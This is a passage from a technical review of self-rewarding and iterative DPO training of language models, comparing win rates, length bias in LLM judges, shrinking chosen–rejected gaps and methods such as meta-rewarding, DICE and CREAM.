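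| Model | Self-rewarding, length-controlled | Self-rewarding, plain | Length | Meta-rewarding, length-controlled | Meta-rewarding, plain | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.47% | 25.10% | 1,943 | 25.47% | 25.10% | 1,943 |
| After first round | 26.93% | 27.12% | 1,983 | 27.85% | 27.62% | 1,949 |
| After second | 30.38% | 29.77% | 1,940 | 32.66% | 33.29% | 2,001 |
| After third | 34.87% | 34.59% | 1,967 | 35.45% | 37.24% | 2,064 |
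| After fourth | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 | 39.44% | 39.45% | 2,003 |

Self-rewarding gained 1.5, 3.5 and 4.5 length-controlled points on AlpacaEval in its first three rounds, but only 0.6 in the fourth. Answer length hardly changed, so it can't explain either the early gains or the small fourth-round gain. Meta-rewarding gained 2.4, 4.8, 2.8 and 4.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. On Arena-Hard, both methods started at 24.2%. Self-rewarding then scored 23.2%, 26.3%, 28.2% and 27.3%, while meta-rewarding scored 25.1%, 27.4%, 27.6% and 29.1%. Each Arena-Hard score is uncertain by about two points either way, so the difference between the methods is less certain than the AlpacaEval results suggest.

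The paper attributes the difference to better judging. Its own measurements give that explanation only partial support.

| Meta-rewarding model | Agreement with people on human answers | Agreement with GPT-4, judge's own top and bottom picks | Agreement with GPT-4, 170 fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 63.2% | 61.7% | 51.5% |
| After first round | 57.7% | 60.1% | 56.5% |
| After second | 66.6% | 61.6% | 55.1% |
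| After third | 63.4% | 63.4% | 58.6% |
| After fourth | 63.0% | 64.5% | 57.4% |

The middle column comes closest to how training uses the judge. In that column, meta-rewarding's advantage was largest after the second round, at 61.6% against 54.9% for self-rewarding. Those two judges picked the pairs for the third round, in which self-rewarding gained more. The advantage had shrunk to about two points by the time the models picked pairs for the fourth round, in which meta-rewarding pulled ahead. Better judging may well have helped, but the timing of meta-rewarding's gains doesn't match the timing of its advantage in judging.

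The two runs also differed in length control, although the paper describes the mechanism as the same. Its appendix lists $\rho$ as 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 over the four rounds of self-rewarding, and 0, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.4 for meta-rewarding. This difference probably doesn't explain the gap in the fourth round, because raising $\rho$ to 0.3 in self-rewarding's fourth round brought its length-controlled win rate only to 35.83%.

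Those settings also undercut the paper's claim that stable lengths prove the length control worked. Self-rewarding had no length control in its second and third rounds, and its answers still didn't grow. The researchers had dropped pairs with very long chosen answers in the first round, and they kept early checkpoints, from the first or second of ten epochs. Llama 3's answers were also close to 2,000 characters from the start, while the Llama 2 model's began at about half that, so extra length may have raised the Llama 3 judge's scores less. Meta-rewarding did need the control. With $\rho$ at 0 in the fourth round, its answers reached 2,212 characters instead of 2,003.

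After one round of training the judge, the meta-judge chose the judgment with the higher score in 98% of comparisons, up from 63%. The judge's average score then rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of five, leaving less room to tell answers apart. The meta-judge also favoured longer judgments, so the same feedback loop can evidently start in the grading. The researchers had to filter out pairs whose chosen judgment was too long.

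### Length bias in newer judges

All the AlpacaEval results above rely on a GPT-4 model from November 2023. Two studies of newer judges reached almost opposite conclusions. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 judges compare 2,391 pairs of MT-Bench answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, wrote 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The table shows how much more often each judge chose the longer answer than the shorter one, and how much more often it chose an answer formatted in markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) than one in plain prose.

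| Judge | Preference for longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

All five judges are among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested, so the disagreement must come from the method. The expanded pairs isolate length by holding content roughly constant, while ordinary pairs also differ in other ways. The near-zero correlations are also odd, because longer answers to real questions often contain more content, and even an unbiased judge should favour them somewhat. Norman and colleagues limit their finding to a single pairwise rubric. The controlled test is more relevant to repeated training, where a model compares similar answers of its own.

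Other recent evidence is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges' scores rise with length. In spoken dialogues, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a preference for longer responses of 17.3% in language models and 12.9% in people, which suggests that much of the judges' bias comes from human taste. Some newer reward models favor shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on correct and incorrect GSM8K solutions, and one based on Llama 8B identified the correct solution 81% of the time when it was concise but only 56% when it was verbose. An older DeBERTa model identified it 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was verbose.

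A grading prompt can add its own bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which 90% of a rubric's weight rewarded things that an answer included, and answers that met those criteria tended to be longer. The five-point prompt in self-rewarding training also mostly rewards what an answer includes. The paper also warns that correcting one bias can shift the pressure of training to another, and Soumik's results make formatting an obvious candidate.

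### The share of the gains that length explains

One way to estimate how much longer answers contribute to a gain in win rate is to see how much of the gain disappears after adjusting for length. The table covers the rounds after each run's first round of preference training for which lengths are known.

| Run | Change in length | Gain in win rate | Length-controlled gain | Share that disappears |
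|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, no penalty | +172% | 27.1 | 16.1 | 41% |
| Liu and colleagues, with penalty | −1% | 19.8 | 21.1 | None |
| Self-rewarding on Llama 3 8B | +1% | 8.3 | 8.6 | None |
| Meta-rewarding on Llama 3 8B | +3% | 11.8 | 11.6 | 2% |
| Self-rewarding on Llama 2 70B | +64% | 5.1 | Unknown | Unknown |

The 41% figure estimates how much of GPT-4's verdicts on the same answers was due to their length. Comparing the penalised and unpenalised runs instead gives an estimate of what training would have achieved if the answers had not grown. The penalised run gained 19.8 points in plain win rate and the unpenalised run gained 27.1, which suggests that length contributed about 27% of the unpenalised gain. But the penalty probably also changed what the model learned, so this estimate isolates the effect of length no better than the first.

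Both figures could be too high or too low. Longer answers sometimes win because they are more useful, and the adjustment removes some of that benefit along with the bias. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research that attributes longer answers' higher win rates mainly to the extra information they contain. The repeated lists about the moon suggest that this was not the main reason in the unpenalised run. In the other direction, the adjustment leaves in place any gain from formatting or other habits that GPT-4 rewards.

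Llama 2 70B's true improvement from M1 to M3 was probably smaller than the reported 10.5 points. Compared with the baseline's answers, M1's were about half as long and M3's were a quarter longer, so adjusting for length would probably raise M1's win rate and lower M3's. OpenChat's starting model, whose answers were also shorter than the baseline's, gained five points from the adjustment. Length could account for anything from a modest share of the reported improvement to nearly all of it.

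## Llama 3.1 8B over four rounds and the shrinking gap between chosen and rejected answers

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed a reason why gains from self-rewarding training slow down, which longer answers don't explain even though they can inflate a gain. Over four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B, the model's best and worst answers to a prompt became more alike as it improved, which left DPO with less to learn from. Taking rejected answers from the initial model raised the final length-controlled win rate from 19.9% to 25.7%. Other experiments also suggest that preference training needs some minimum difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers. But the mathematical argument that updates vanish is weak, and progress slowed even when the rejected answers came from the initial model.

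### Uneven gains

The run started from the same fine-tuned model as the SPIN runs on Llama 3.1 8B. The model graded its own answers on Yuan and colleagues' five-point scale, and the researchers trained it for one epoch per round. GPT-4o again judged all three tests.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.73 | 5.96 | 1,324 | 6.3 | 4.81 |
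| Iteration 0 | 13.29 | 10.99 | 1,567 | 6.7 | 5.33 |
| Iteration 1 | 17.00 | 15.71 | 1,789 | 7.7 | 5.60 |
| Iteration 2 | 17.54 | 17.08 | 1,865 | 9.4 | 5.74 |
| Iteration 3 | 19.92 | 19.69 | 1,882 | 8.8 | 5.66 |

The length-controlled win rate rose by 4.6, 3.7, 0.5 and 2.4 points. The gains were smaller in the last two rounds, but the drop to 0.5 at iteration 2 and the rise to 2.4 after it may be noise, since each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.4 points. The last-round dips on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench are no more certain. Arena-Hard scores have a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. The MT-Bench dip came entirely from follow-up questions, where the score fell from 4.89 to 4.66, while the score on opening questions rose slightly.

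Answer length also levelled off, growing by 243, 222, 76 and 17 characters over the four rounds. Adjusting for length removes about 24% of the gain in win rate between iterations 0 and 3, compared with 41% in the unpenalised OpenChat run.

Llama 3.1 8B improved slightly on tests with known answers, unlike Llama 2 70B, whose scores fell. Over the four rounds, its GSM8K score rose from 53.0% to 55.0%, TruthfulQA from 50.5% to 51.8%, and HumanEval, a programming test, from 22.0% to 23.8%. Most of the gains came in the first two rounds, and afterwards none of these scores moved by more than 0.4 points.

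### From similar answers to smaller updates

To compare rounds by one standard, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers. The average gap between their scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size. Over the same rounds, the cosine similarity between the model's last-layer vectors for the two answers increased.

The researchers link this to slower learning through the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines each update:

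$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\underbrace{\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)}_{\text{direction}}.$$

Here $\hat r$ is β times the margin. Since the weight resets to 0.5 at the start of every round, any weakening at that point must come from the direction term. If the two answers were identical, the gradient raising the probability of one would cancel the gradient lowering the probability of the other.

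Their theorem extends this to answers that are merely similar. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the vectors for the two answers, then

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\|\le C\,\|h_w-h_l\|.$$

The proof treats the gradient as a smooth function of the vector. Between two points, such a function can change by at most the distance between them times $C$, its steepest slope along the way. As the vectors converge, the difference between the gradients must shrink to zero, and training stalls.

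The proof of the bound assumes a smooth, one-to-one correspondence between answers and vectors, which text doesn't satisfy because answers are sequences of separate tokens. Suppose the chosen answer to the Southampton question is "Most commuters take the bus" and the rejected one is "Buses are the most popular choice". They mean almost the same thing and their vectors may be very close, but at the first word the update still raises the probability of "Most" and lowers that of "Buses", just as it would if the two answers disagreed. Two smaller problems are that $C$ can differ from pair to pair and grow between rounds, and that cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors, so a high similarity doesn't guarantee a small distance.

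Even if the bound held, it would show only that updates can become small. A model that receives no updates doesn't change, so a vanishing gradient can't explain a real fall in quality. Llama 3.1 8B also kept improving while the gap closed. Its win rate rose in every round, and the last gain was larger than the one before.

### What a smaller gap does to training

A smaller quality gap could still slow learning without making individual updates vanish. Because a model's probabilities always sum to one, its log-probability gradient averages to zero over its own answers:

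$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

If the model assigned the labels "chosen" and "rejected" at random, each pair would still change its weights, but over many pairs the changes would cancel. If the labels follow a real but slight difference in quality, a slight push towards quality remains, with as much noise as before. The usual optimisers largely divide out the size of the gradient, so the weights would keep changing, but less of the change would improve quality. Any consistent bias in the grading, such as a preference for longer answers, would also remain. On this account, a shrinking gap between chosen and rejected answers leads to drift as well as a plateau.

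Measuring gradients at the start of each round would help decide between the two accounts. If Wang and colleagues are right, gradients from single pairs should shrink. If the averaging account is right, they should stay large while their average shrinks. The researchers report scores and similarities but no gradient sizes.

The size of the gap depends on how much the answers vary and how well the model can rank them. Wang and colleagues sample seven answers per prompt in their own method, and presumably they did the same for this baseline. If answer quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, perfect ranking would give an average gap of $2.70\,s$ between the best and worst of seven answers. That gap shrinks in proportion to $s$ as the answers become more uniform.

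Here, however, the model chose the answers and GPT-4o-mini measured the gap. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected gap is $2.70\,\rho\,s$. The following values are invented:

| Spread of quality, s | Correlation, ρ | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.16 |

A ninefold fall could come from a ninefold fall in the variety of answers alone. It could equally come from a threefold fall in variety and a threefold fall in correlation, which would make the model's worsening judgement half of the problem. Variety and correlation tend to fall together, because similar answers are harder to rank. Scores bunching near the top of the five-point scale may add to the effect. The growing similarity of the vectors suggests that the answers did become more uniform, but it doesn't show by how much.

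### Rejecting the initial model's answers

The remedy, Temporal Self-Rewarding, changes both halves of the pair. For the rejected half, the current model and the initial model each write seven answers, and the current model scores all fourteen. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one. As training goes on, the rejected answer increasingly tends to come from the initial model. Wang and colleagues call this anchored rejection.

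To improve the chosen answers, the researchers first train a provisional next model on these pairs. This model writes seven more answers, and the current model scores them. If the best one scores higher than the existing chosen answer, it becomes the chosen answer. The researchers then discard the provisional model and train the current model on the improved pairs.

An ablation, which leaves out part of a method to see how much that part contributes, tested anchored rejection alone. These are length-controlled win rates, with plain win rates in brackets:

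| Model | Self-rewarding | Anchored rejection only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 0 | 13.29 (10.99) | 14.35 (11.61) | 20.48 or 24.08 (19.07) |
| Iteration 1 | 17.00 (15.71) | 20.96 (19.69) | 27.94 (29.44) |
| Iteration 2 | 17.54 (17.08) | 24.75 (27.20) | – |
| Iteration 3 | 19.92 (19.69) | 25.73 (29.06) | – |

Anchored rejection helped more after iteration 0, which is the best evidence for the proposed cause. In iteration 0, the current model is the initial model, so the method only changes the rejected answer from the worst of seven to the worst of fourteen from the same model. If scores follow a bell curve, this widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers only from 2.70 to 3.06 standard deviations, and the win rate was only one point higher than with ordinary self-rewarding. The advantage grew to 4.0 and then 7.2 points as the current model moved further from the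 initial one, before falling to 5.8.

The gains still shrank with anchored rejection. They were 5.6, 6.6, 3.8 and 1.0 points over the four rounds, and the last was smaller than ordinary self-rewarding's. The last round looks better on Arena-Hard, where the score rose from 11.4 to 13.4. According to the appendix, the method keeps the gradient strong by keeping $\hat r$ large, but the formula implies the opposite, because a large $\hat r$ makes a pair's weight small.

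*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that lowering the probability of a rejected answer helps less and less once the answer is already very improbable, and can make good answers less probable too. In one run on a small model, DPO lowered the log-probability of rejected answers by 26.4 and that of chosen answers by 11.9, while the most probable outputs became more probable. The initial model's answers probably become improbable under later models, so they may eventually become poor training material, and progress could still fade.

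Part of the benefit also comes from longer answers. The initial model's test answers averaged 1,324 characters and those of the iteration 1 model 1,789, so using the initial model's answers as the rejected ones makes it easy to tell chosen from rejected by length. Adjusting for length removes 35% of the gain in win rate between iterations 0 and 3 with anchored rejection, compared with 24% for ordinary self-rewarding. With both changes, answers reached 2,063 characters after only two rounds.

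The provisional model's contribution is less clear. The final 27.94% is 2.2 points above anchored rejection alone, but the plain win rates differ by only 0.4 points, and either difference could be chance. The first-round results don't help much, because the paper's main table gives 20.48% and its ablation table gives 24.08% for the same model. Two appendix tables agree with the lower figure. One round with both changes takes two training runs, so it is fairer to compare it with anchored rejection at iteration 1, which scored 20.96%. The provisional model had therefore added either nothing or three points at that stage, depending on which figure is correct.

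The four-round baseline and the two-round remedy require similar amounts of training, with four DPO runs each. The remedy uses half as many prompts but generates 21 answers to each instead of seven, so its models write and grade about 50% more answers in total. Using anchored rejection alone for four rounds doubles the baseline total. Ordinary self-rewarding with fourteen answers per prompt would have been a useful control, since more candidates widen the gap between chosen and rejected answers even without using the initial model.

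### The same method on other models

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other models. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Model | Start | Self-rewarding, iterations 0 to 3 | Both changes, iterations 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.99 | 3.93, 2.74, 2.57, 3.37 | 4.79, 3.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.45 | 19.82, 21.66, 20.24, 21.53 | 27.85, 34.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.72 | 17.98, 18.97, 26.15, 25.48 | 32.11, 30.58 |
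| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.96 | 29.42, 33.51, 33.14, 35.57 | 30.33, 38.70 |

Qwen came closest to a plateau under ordinary self-rewarding and gained most from the remedy, which fits the explanation. Mistral fits it less well, because it gained only one point at iteration 1 and then seven at iteration 2, when its chosen and rejected answers should have been more alike. The 70B model's Arena-Hard score rose from 34.8 to 38.9 in its last round of ordinary self-rewarding, and the remedy finished less than a point ahead in plain win rate. The researchers report the shrinking gap only for Llama 3.1 8B. Measuring it on Mistral would be a good test of the explanation, which implies that the gap should have been wide before the seven-point gain.

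### Independent tests of the gap

Two other groups varied the gap directly. Both started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, and trained it once per dataset instead of in rounds.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, built 21 datasets from seven sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, always choosing the larger model's answer over the smaller one's. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The average score over eleven benchmarks rose with the gap between the two models' GPT-4o scores until that gap reached about 0.55 points, and wider gaps brought no further benefit.

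The ninefold fall looks serious against that threshold. GPT-4o-mini scored Llama's answers with a five-point prompt, so even the largest possible gap of five would have shrunk to 0.56. The real gap must have started well below five, so the last rounds were in the range where a smaller gap reduced performance in Geng and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is only rough because the two scoring methods differ.

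In their simplest experiment, they trained a small Llama model on pairs of answers and varied the number of bold section headings in each. When the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, the model's own average rose from 5.9 headings to 81.1, even though neither answer in a pair had more than three. When both answers had three, leaving no gap between them, the average rose only to 6.1.

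They also ran something close to anchored rejection, training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the weaker Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The direction of these changes supports Wang and colleagues, but the effect of this single round was small.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen answers matters much more than the gap between chosen and rejected answers. They used a reward model to sort answers by quality, then kept the chosen answers fixed while changing the rejected ones.

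| What changed | Gap between chosen and rejected | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected answers, with better chosen answers | 1.92 → 3.54 | 31.6 → 33.0 |
| Rejected answers, with weaker chosen answers | 1.34 → 4.51 | 28.4 → 29.2 |
| Quality of chosen answers, at a large gap | About 3.5 throughout | 24.3 → 33.0 |
| Quality of chosen answers, at a small gap | About 1.4 throughout | 21.3 → 28.4 |

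Widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, while improving the chosen answers added 7 to 9. Pan and colleagues also prove that a shrinking gap need not hurt when the chosen answers are good and fixed and the rejected ones come from the current model, as in SPIN but not in self-rewarding. Under these conditions, the rejected answers' contributions to the gradient average to roughly zero, as explained earlier, and DPO behaves much like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

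These results are compatible if the gap matters only when it is small. Pan and colleagues never tested a gap near zero, and their smallest gap may already have been past the point where the benefits level off. A small effect could also grow over repeated rounds. A wider gap in one round produces a slightly better model, which generates better chosen answers for the next, so anchored rejection may improve the chosen answers without changing how they are selected. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected answer in a pair can dominate DPO's updates, which is another reason why changing only the rejected answers could have a large effect.

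Besides stalling training, a small gap could make a model worse, which the vanishing-gradient argument doesn't predict. Two of the 21 Qwen datasets left the model below its starting point, and in both the chosen answers came from the largest model and the rejected ones from the second- or third-largest. Geng and colleagues saw the probabilities of both kinds of answer fall during training and suggest that the model was learning to avoid good answers. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes a similar failure when chosen and rejected answers share many tokens. Training then pushes the rejected answer's probability down more strongly than it pushes the chosen answer's up, and both become less probable.

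### Changing the judge

The slowdown could instead come from the model's own scores reinforcing themselves. *TEMPO* (2026) attributes plateaus in self-rewarding reinforcement learning to this effect and periodically recalibrates the scorer on labelled data to prevent it. The methods it discusses mostly reward a model's certainty or similar internal signals, so the result doesn't directly apply to a model that grades answers.

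Wang and colleagues ran a rough test of this possibility when they replaced the model's own scores with those of AutoJ, a fixed external judge. With the 13-billion-parameter AutoJ, ordinary self-rewarding reached length-controlled win rates of 14.6%, 19.4%, 21.4% and 19.6%. Progress slowed even though the judge could not reinforce itself, which favours an explanation based on the answers. But the plain win rate kept rising, from 14.3% to 28.9%, so longer answers may account for much of the difference. The remedy's plain win rate also rose with this judge, from 31.3% to 35.4% between its two rounds, while its length-controlled rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9%.

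## Small models that get worse in the third round

In several runs on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, scores fell after one or two self-generated rounds instead of levelling off. The longest of these runs lasted five rounds, and the model's score fell further in each round after the first. The most likely cause is that the models judged their own answers badly, although reused prompts may have contributed. Limiting how much each preference pair could change the model prevented most of the decline.

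### A reward taken from the model's own training

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, found a way for a model to score its answers without a grading prompt. After one round of DPO, the trained model and its reference model can together score any new answer through the reward implied by DPO. The researchers' method, DICE, subtracts a length penalty from this reward to give the score

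$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}-\alpha|y|,$$

where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the latest model, $\pi_{t-2}$ is the one before it and $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters. An answer scores well if the last round of training made it more probable. The researchers set $\alpha$ so that chosen and rejected answers have about the same average length. Without this penalty, the chosen answers in one first-round dataset averaged 1,031 characters more than the rejected ones.

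The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the best- and worst-scoring ones form a pair. Pairs from the original DPO data make up half of the training set for Zephyr-7B-beta and a tenth for a version of Llama 3 8B. Both models had already been through DPO on UltraFeedback, so DICE's third round was their fourth round of DPO. The Zephyr model in the SPIN experiments had been through only supervised fine-tuning before SPIN. For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary self-rewarding on both models with Yuan and colleagues' five-point prompt.

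The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with plain win rates in brackets.

| Model | Zephyr, DICE | Zephyr, LLM judge | Llama 3, DICE | Llama 3, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.69 (10.71) | 12.69 (10.71) | 18.20 (15.50) | 18.20 (15.50) |
| After first round | 19.03 (17.67) | 15.36 (17.81) | 25.08 (25.77) | 20.30 (21.31) |
| After second | 20.71 (20.16) | 14.14 (17.89) | 27.55 (30.99) | 21.80 (22.42) |
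| After third | 14.02 (15.30) | 13.95 (17.23) | 20.61 (26.18) | 16.86 (19.78) |

In the third round, DICE lost 6.7 points on Zephyr and 6.9 on Llama 3, both more than three times the standard error. The plain win rates fell too, so the adjustment for length can't be the whole explanation. With the LLM judge, Llama 3 lost 4.9 points and ended below its starting score. With the same judge, Zephyr peaked after the first round and barely changed in the third.

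DICE's score has a weakness that could explain part of this. In the first round, it compares a model trained on UltraFeedback with the model before that training, so it reflects UltraFeedback's preferences. In the second round, it reflects whatever changed in the first, which came partly from the model's own labels. By the third round, it is another step removed from the outside data. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that the labels agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs from Zephyr's first round. Repeating that check in the third round would show whether the labels had deteriorated. But this weakness can't explain why Llama 3 also got worse with the prompted judge, which doesn't use DICE's score.

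### Whether reused prompts are to blame

Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest a simpler cause for the third-round drop, which is that they used the same prompts in every round. They suspect that new prompts, which other groups used, would reduce the drop, but they did not test this.

Some of their other results fit the idea. When they trained Zephyr for two rounds on only the original UltraFeedback pairs, reusing both prompts and answers, its length-controlled win rate fell from 13.4% after the first round to 5.0% after the second. But Llama 3's win rate rose slightly with the same training, from 20.2% to 21.0%. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on new prompts in each round, and it improved for four rounds.

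New prompts were not enough in another experiment. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B for three rounds and drew a fresh random sample of 4,000 prompts for each one. They tried three ways of scoring the answers: a prompted LLM judge, DPO's implicit reward (the kind of score DICE uses) and an external reward model. They also ran the prompted judge on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a stronger starting model. These are length-controlled win rates:

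| Model | Mistral, LLM judge | Mistral, implicit reward | Mistral, external reward model | Mistral-Instruct, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.65 | 10.66 | 10.18 | 23.52 |
| After first round | 12.58 | 10.43 | 12.09 | 26.74 |
| After second | 11.37 | 12.52 | 14.09 | 24.82 |
| After third | 10.74 | 14.15 | 15.91 | 24.01 |

With the prompted judge, both models peaked after one round. The later losses of 1.8 and 2.7 points are small enough to be chance, but neither model improved further. Judged on plain win rate alone, Mistral-Instruct would have seemed to keep improving, because that rate rose from 26.1% to 28.4% while the model's answers grew by half, from 1,916 to 2,871 characters.

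The other two scoring methods used prompts sampled in the same way, and both models were still improving in the third round. The choice of scorer therefore mattered, and prompt reuse can't have caused the stall, though it may have made DICE's third round worse. Rerunning that round with new prompts and no other changes would show whether it did.

### How judging errors build up

Zhou and colleagues also compared the prompted judge with the implicit reward inside the same Mistral-7B model. The two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round. If one scorer is right with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, then

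$$P(\text{agree})-P(\text{disagree})=(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

When they disagree half the time, the left side is zero, so at least one of them must be doing no better than chance, probably the prompted judge. On RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs with known preferences, Mistral-7B's prompted judge was right about 50% of the time and Mistral-Instruct's about 60%. The judge in the Llama 2 70B run ordered about 80% of human answer pairs correctly, although on a different test.

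Even a judge that starts out well can stop being good enough as the answers improve. Suppose one answer is better than another by $d$, and the judge's score for each is its true quality plus an independent random error with standard deviation $s$. The judge puts them in the right order with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative probability. The $\sqrt2$ is there because both scores contain an error. At $d=2s$, the judge is right 92% of the time. If $d$ becomes nine times smaller, as the measured score gap did on Llama 3.1 8B, that falls to 56%.

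Random errors like these mostly slow training. Detecting the same preference with equal confidence would take about 45 times as many pairs at 56% accuracy as at 92%.

A consistent bias can also make the model worse. Suppose the judge adds a bonus of $0.5s$ to any answer with confidently stated figures, such as the invented percentages about commuters in Southampton. Since invented figures make an answer worse, the bonus often goes to the worse answer in a pair. The right-hand column shows what happens in those cases.

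| True gap | Correct without bias | Correct when the worse answer gets the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 2s | 92% | 86% |
| s | 76% | 64% |
| 0.5s | 64% | 50% |
| 0.22s | 56% | 42% |

While the gap is wide, the bias does little harm. Once the gap falls below $0.5s$, the judge picks the worse answer more often than the better one, and training moves the model towards invented figures. A model could therefore improve, peak and then decline even if its judge never changed. In self-rewarding training, the judge also changes, and each round trains the new judge on choices that include the previous judge's mistakes.

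This is only a model of what might be happening, and none of these experiments measured $d$, $s$ or the size of the bias. Llama 3.1 8B kept improving while its gap shrank, so its judge's biases must have been mild or mostly harmless.

### A penalty for rankings that change

In *CREAM*, researchers at the University of North Carolina and elsewhere tried to limit this decline by checking whether the model ranked answers the same way from one round to the next. They first fine-tuned each model on about 3,400 Open Assistant examples. In each round after that, the model wrote five answers per prompt and ranked them by implicit reward, measured against the initial model. The previous round's model then ranked the same answers.

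Five answers make ten pairs. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how well two rankings match, is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total. If the two models agree on seven pairs and disagree on three, $\tau=0.4$. The consistency rate is

$$C=\frac{\tau+1}{2},$$

which is simply the share of pairs on which they agree, 0.7 in this case. The researchers average it over all prompts and use the average in the loss:

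$$L=C\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w).$$

The second term trains on the same pair with the labels swapped. Together, the two terms weight each update in proportion to $C-\sigma(\beta\cdot\text{margin})$. In ordinary DPO, $C$ is 1, so the weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. If $C$ is 0.7, the weight reaches zero when $\sigma$ is 0.7 and becomes negative above that, so the penalty limits how far training can separate the two answers.

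The researchers tested the models on five benchmarks with known answers: two sets of school science questions, elementary science facts, social situations and GSM8K. The table gives average scores. *CREAM* calls the seed model M1, so M3 is the model after two rounds of training on self-generated data.

| Model | Llama 3 8B, no penalty | Llama 3 8B, penalty | Llama 2 7B, no penalty | Llama 2 7B, penalty | Llama 2 13B, no penalty | Llama 2 13B, penalty |
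|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, seed data only | 80.24 | 80.24 | 49.35 | 49.35 | 55.41 | 55.41 |
| M2, first round | 80.99 | 81.72 | 48.00 | 48.83 | 54.88 | 56.11 |
| M3, second round | 80.71 | 83.37 | 40.08 | 50.51 | 49.33 | 57.46 |

Without the penalty, Llama 2 7B lost almost eight points in the second round, the 13B model lost more than five, and Llama 3 8B hardly changed. The 13B model's GSM8K score fell from 36.1% at M1 to 20.8% at M3. The researchers say they divided their prompts between the rounds, so prompt reuse is unlikely to explain the losses. With the penalty, all three models improved in the second round.

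According to the paper, the penalty stops the model from learning too much from pairs whose order is doubtful, but the results support this only partly. The researchers average $C$ over all prompts, so every pair in a round gets the same value, even pairs that both models ranked with complete agreement. When they gave each prompt its own value, Llama 3 scored 82.24 at M3, about a point lower than with the average. They also tried a constant $C$, found by search, with no ranking comparison. That brought Llama 2 7B to 49.95 at M3, only half a point below the full method, so nearly all the benefit on that model came from the penalty itself. On Llama 3, the constant value reached 81.29, so the measured consistency seems to have added something there.

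For the first round, *CREAM* also gives the average consistency between M1 and M2 as 0.39 in one table and 0.73 in another. At 0.39, the swapped labels would outweigh the original ones, and training would push the model slightly towards the answers it had ranked worst. If that happened, Llama 3's 1.5-point gain in that round would be hard to reconcile with the idea that its rankings were a useful guide.

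Agreement between rounds also doesn't prove accuracy, because two successive models can share the same bias. To test the effect of a better judge, the researchers used an external reward model together with the benchmarks' correct answers. Llama 2 7B then rose to 58.86 in the first round and 59.35 in the second, far above the self-rewarded versions. Even with the better judge, Llama 3 fell from 83.09 to 82.12 in the second round, mostly because its GSM8K score dropped by 4.8 points.

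### Agreement between two scorers

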